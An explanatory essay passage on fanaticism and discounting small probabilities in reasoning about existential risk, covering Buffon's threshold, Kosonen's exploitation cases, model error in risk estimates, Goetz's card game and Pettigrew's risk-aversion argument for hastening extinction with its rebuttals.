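The most popular practical proposal is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton calls this "Nicolausian discounting" after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. According to *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, Bernoulli proposed it in 1714. The naturalist Buffon later suggested a threshold of one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day.

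Monton argues from the fact that people live only once. Maximising expected value works well over a very long series of gambles, but nobody lives long enough to average out bets with a one in a trillion chance of success. Wilkinson finds this more convincing for personal choices than for moral ones. How well the world goes depends on the choices of a vast number of people, so the series of gambles may be long even if each life is short. But this reply doesn't fit extinction well, because extinction ends the series.

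Nicholas Smith, another philosopher, starts from the limits of human precision. Nobody can measure probabilities exactly, so a workable rule has to allow some margin of error. If people may ignore outcomes with zero probability, they may also ignore outcomes with a probability below some small ε. Wilkinson objects that this new rule needs a margin too. If people may ignore anything below ε, they may ignore anything below 2ε, then 3ε, until they may ignore everything. (Smith prefers a version with a threshold that varies from case to case, which can be compatible with fanaticism.)

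Any rule that ignores probabilities below a threshold faces a serious problem when attempts are repeated. Suppose the threshold is one in 10,000 and each attempt to misuse a technology has a one in 100,000 chance of ending civilisation. Someone who applies the rule to each attempt separately will ignore all of them. But if there are 300,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95%.

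The same problem arises when a risk is divided over time. A risk of 1% a year is about one in 36,500 a day, so a guard who applied Buffon's threshold to each day separately would ignore the risk every day.

The obvious fix is to apply the threshold for ignoring small probabilities to a whole series of actions rather than to each one. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill had used seat belts as evidence that people rightly act on very small probabilities. A seat belt is very unlikely to save a life on any one journey, but *Some thoughts on fanaticism* treats wearing one as a way to reduce an overall risk that isn't tiny. However, it is hard to decide what belongs in the series, which might be one journey, one driver's lifetime or every journey anyone ever makes. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that ignoring improbable possibilities always makes the answer depend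 on how one divides them up.

Grouping does help to separate repeated attacks from Pascal's mugging. A million independent attackers are far more dangerous than one. But if muggers all claim the same magical powers, the chance of a reward stays tiny however many muggers there are, because those powers either exist or don't.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a more careful rule, *tail discounting*, which ranks the possible outcomes of a choice from worst to best and ignores the extreme ends, except to break ties. This avoids a problem with simpler rules, which can ignore every outcome if someone describes the outcomes in enough detail that each is improbable. But the threshold still produces strange results. A chance just below the threshold of creating 10^80 good lives is no better than a chance just above it of creating one. And if the threshold is one in 100,000, the rule still allows someone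 to sacrifice any certain good for a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a large enough prize.

The philosopher Petra Kosonen compared several versions of discounting and found that people who use them can be exploited. Suppose someone ignores any chance below 1%. They own a ticket that wins an enormous prize if a coin lands heads and a later draw with a 1.8% chance also succeeds. The total chance is 0.9%, so they will sell the ticket for a dollar. If the coin then lands heads, the chance rises to 1.8% and they will pay a fortune to buy the ticket back.

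A government with the same rule would ignore a plot with a 0.9% chance of ending civilisation, then treat it as an emergency once the attackers had completed a step at which half of such plots fail. By then, the plot might be much harder to stop.

Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for discounting small probabilities leads either to verdicts much like the fanatic's or to cyclic preferences. Letting the threshold vary with the context doesn't solve the problem. Putting a ceiling on utility avoids thresholds, but Kosonen found that if value is the sum of each person's wellbeing, a ceiling can favour options that are better for nobody and worse for some.

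### Three numbers that are easy to confuse

People who call existential risk "tiny" may mean the chance of a catastrophe, the chance that a single attempt causes one, or the difference one person can make. These can differ by many powers of ten. Suppose there will be 10,000 independent attempts this century, and a protective programme funded equally by 100,000 contributors would stop one in ten of them.

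| Quantity | Size in the example |
|---|---|
| Chance that one attempt causes catastrophe | 1 in a million |
| Chance of catastrophe this century | 1 in 100 |
| Reduction achieved by the programme | 1 in 1,000 |
| One contributor's share of that reduction | 1 in 100 million |

Under Buffon's threshold, the century's risk and the programme's effect are both large enough to count, but a single attempt and a single contribution are too small. If every contributor ignores their own share, the programme gets no money, even though they would all agree it was worth funding. For this reason, Kosonen has argued that we should consider what people achieve together when we discount small probabilities. If we count only people alive now, the programme saves eight million lives on average, or 80 per contributor.

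After attending a conference on effective altruism in 2015, the journalist Dylan Matthews objected that a donor cannot tell whether a donation to research on the dangers of AI has a 10^−15 or a 10^−50 chance of success. *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* replies that he gave no reason to think the chance was anywhere near that small, and that being very unsure about something is different from thinking it very unlikely.

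The essay also quotes Rob Wiblin's comparison to volunteering in an American presidential campaign. A volunteer has perhaps a one in 100,000 to one in ten million chance of changing the result. People may doubt that the candidates differ enough to make volunteering worthwhile, but nobody dismisses it on principle because the chance is low.

The comparison shows that a small personal effect is no reason to do nothing, but not that any particular donation has even that much effect. Political scientists can estimate a volunteer's influence from past elections and margins of victory, but nobody has comparable records for preventing extinction. One commenter defended Matthews on these grounds, pointing out that a $1,000 donation is a good investment only if its chance of success is above some minimum, and nobody had good evidence for such a minimum.

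Estimates of the chance of catastrophe from engineered pathogens range from a few per cent over a century to well under one in 10,000. A government that acted on the highest estimates could not fairly be accused of fanaticism, because it takes risks of a few per cent seriously in every other area. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2100, one in 10,000, equals Buffon's threshold, although most modern defenders of discounting would set the threshold far lower.

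Showing that catastrophe is fairly likely answers only half of the objection, because the benefit of preventing it may still depend on something very improbable. If humanity faces a constant risk of 0.1% a century, its chance of lasting another million years is about one in 22,000. Anyone who uses Buffon's threshold would have to ignore that long future, even while taking this century's risk seriously. They could still spend a great deal to protect people alive now and their near descendants, but could not use Bostrom's 10^16 lives to justify it.

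### When the estimate may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg have a formula for their point that a tiny estimate of risk is only as reliable as the argument behind it. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument for safety is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

A safety report supplies only P(X|A), the probability of disaster if the report's argument is sound. For the Large Hadron Collider, the assessors put this at no more than one in 10^31. They based this limit on cosmic rays, which had already put the Sun through the equivalent of about a billion complete runs of the collider's programme without destroying it. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is seriously flawed and, if it is, a one in a million chance that the collider destroys the Earth. The total probability of disaster is then about 10^−31 + 10^−9, or practically one in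 a billion.

Physicists could lower the report's figure from 10^−31 to 10^−40 and the estimated risk would still be one in a billion. They would do better to find a second argument for safety that doesn't rely on the first. If each argument independently has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the estimated risk falls to one in 10^12. If there is also a one in 10,000 chance that the two share a mistaken assumption, the risk is about one in 10^10.

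The formula does not give a value for P(X|not A), and a flawed argument for safety is not evidence of danger. The figure of one in a million in the example was invented. Replacing it with one in a thousand or one in a trillion would change the result in proportion, and it is hard to see what experiment could show which figure is right.

Goetz thought that intelligent people who had seriously considered a disaster should generally give it a probability above one in a billion. With any such minimum, the total risk grows with the number of disasters people can imagine. If somebody lists 10,000 separate ways for the world to end and gives each a one-in-a-million chance, the combined risk is about 1%, even without evidence for any of them.

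Model error can also make high estimates too high. Suppose an argument implies a 10% risk of extinction but has only a 20% chance of being sound, and the risk is one in 10,000 if it isn't. The same formula gives 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 0.01%, or about 2%, which is a fifth of the original estimate.

Choosing between programmes adds another bias. If a hundred programmes are equally good, but each one's estimated value is equally likely to be ten times too high or too low, a donor who picks the highest estimate will almost certainly pick one that is ten times too high. The bias is worst where evidence is scarcest, which is a reason to distrust the largest claims about preventing extinction, though not to treat the programmes behind them as worthless.

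### Staking everything again and again

Premise 5 relies on expected value to justify extreme caution, but the same method can also justify recklessness with civilisation. In the discussion after his 2009 essay, Goetz described a card game with an endless deck. Half the cards have a star, which doubles the player's utility for the rest of their life. One card in ten has a skull, which kills the player. The others do nothing.

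If death counts as zero, each draw multiplies expected utility by 0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 0, or 1.4. Someone who maximises expected utility should therefore draw, and should draw again after every card they survive. Twenty draws multiply their expected utility by about 837 but leave them only a 12% chance of being alive, and a player who never stops is certain to die.

Some of Goetz's readers replied that people find the game absurd because they imagine doubling their money or pleasure, and each doubling would matter less than the last. But in the game utility itself doubles, which already accounts for this effect. One reader pointed out that people can usually stake only part of what they have. A gambler who bets a small share of their wealth each time can benefit from favourable odds without going broke, but humanity cannot stake only part of its survival on a dangerous technology.

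A ceiling on utility protects the player less than one might expect. If utility can never exceed a thousand times its starting level, the player should still keep drawing until ten stars have appeared, and has only a 16% chance of living that long.

Civilisation could face a milder version of the game. Suppose each new technology carries a 1% risk of extinction but makes the whole future 2% better if humanity survives. The expected value of the future rises by just under 1% each time, so every technology is worth accepting. After a hundred such technologies, the expected value is about 2.7 times its original level, but the chance of survival has fallen to 37%.

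In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao argues that all but the most risk-averse people, when they think about a long series of choices as a whole, would want every choice in it to maximise expected value. This argument is convincing where gains and losses add up, as when a health service funds thousands of separate treatments and some fail. It is much less convincing where one loss cancels every earlier gain and prevents any further gains.

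### An argument for hastening extinction

Giving extra weight to the worst outcomes, as someone who fears catastrophe naturally might, does not always favor preventing extinction, because some outcomes may be worse than extinction. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, argues that moderate risk aversion could make it better to bring humanity to an end sooner.

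He compares four futures, measuring their value in years of extremely happy life.

| Future | Value | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| A billion years, nearly everyone very happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long but mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10^11 | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1 in 100 |
| A billion years, nearly everyone in misery | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can support a fund that lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, or a foundation that works for a peaceful end to humanity and raises the chance of extinction by the same amount. The chances of the other futures change in proportion. Supporting the fund has the highest expected value, about a billion happy life-years more than doing nothing, because the long happy future is a hundred times as likely as the long miserable one.

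Pettigrew then replaces expected value with a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, in which people may give more weight to worse outcomes. The theory takes the chance p of doing at least as well as a given outcome and transforms it with a risk function, which in Pettigrew's example is p^1.5. An outcome's weight is the transformed chance of doing at least that well minus the transformed chance of doing better. Someone with this function is cautious, but not strangely so. They would rather see 36 new species of bird for certain than have a 50% chance of seeing a hundred, since 0.5^1.5 is about 0.35.

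The weight of the long happy future falls from one in 100,000 to about one in 32 million, while that of the long miserable future rises from one in ten million to about one in 6.7 million. The miserable future now counts nearly five times as much as the happy one. Preventing extinction makes both more likely, so on balance it looks harmful.

Pettigrew extends the argument to people who are not risk-averse themselves. He imagines a climber leading a group of eight roped together on a dangerous mountain. Five would risk going on, but three would not, and a fall would injure them all. He thinks the leader should turn back, and concludes that people choosing for others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Future generations will probably include many cautious people, so everyone might have to choose on their behalf as a risk-averse person would.

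He doesn't endorse the conclusion. Many readers will take it as a reason to reject one of the assumptions, and he says he doesn't know which response is right. He shows that the result holds for any starting probability of extinction but can reverse if art, knowledge and other achievements make the happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable.

The ranking also depends on the probability of misery. With his other figures unchanged, it reverses if the chance of the long miserable future is below about one in 24 million instead of one in ten million. Nobody can tell those two probabilities apart. Mogensen (2023) notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that even optimists such as Parfit and Ord write about how good the future could be rather than how good it will be.

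In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) dispute that we need to adopt other people's attitudes to risk. They offer the simpler explanation that the leader in the climbing case should not expose people to serious harm without their consent. This also explains why a doctor may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even without knowing how cautious the patient is.

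Future people pose a special difficulty, because our choices affect who will exist and what they will be like. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine a parent who can have a child now or a different child later. The first child would face an uncertain life and grow up cautious, while the second would have a secure life and grow up loving risk. Either choice turns out to be wrong, because the cautious child's attitude to risk favours having waited and the risk-loving child's favours having taken the gamble.

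Their most practical objection is that causing extinction is a poor way to prevent misery. Someone who fears a billion years of oppression could work against permanent dictatorship, factory farming or war. If two actions reduce the chance of a miserable future equally, the one that makes good and middling futures more likely is better than the one that makes extinction more likely, whatever one's attitude to risk.

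They also doubt that a peaceful end is possible, since it would require everyone to stop having children. Realistic methods would involve wars, weapons or a ruined climate, and any of these would be far more likely to leave survivors in a worse world than to kill everyone.
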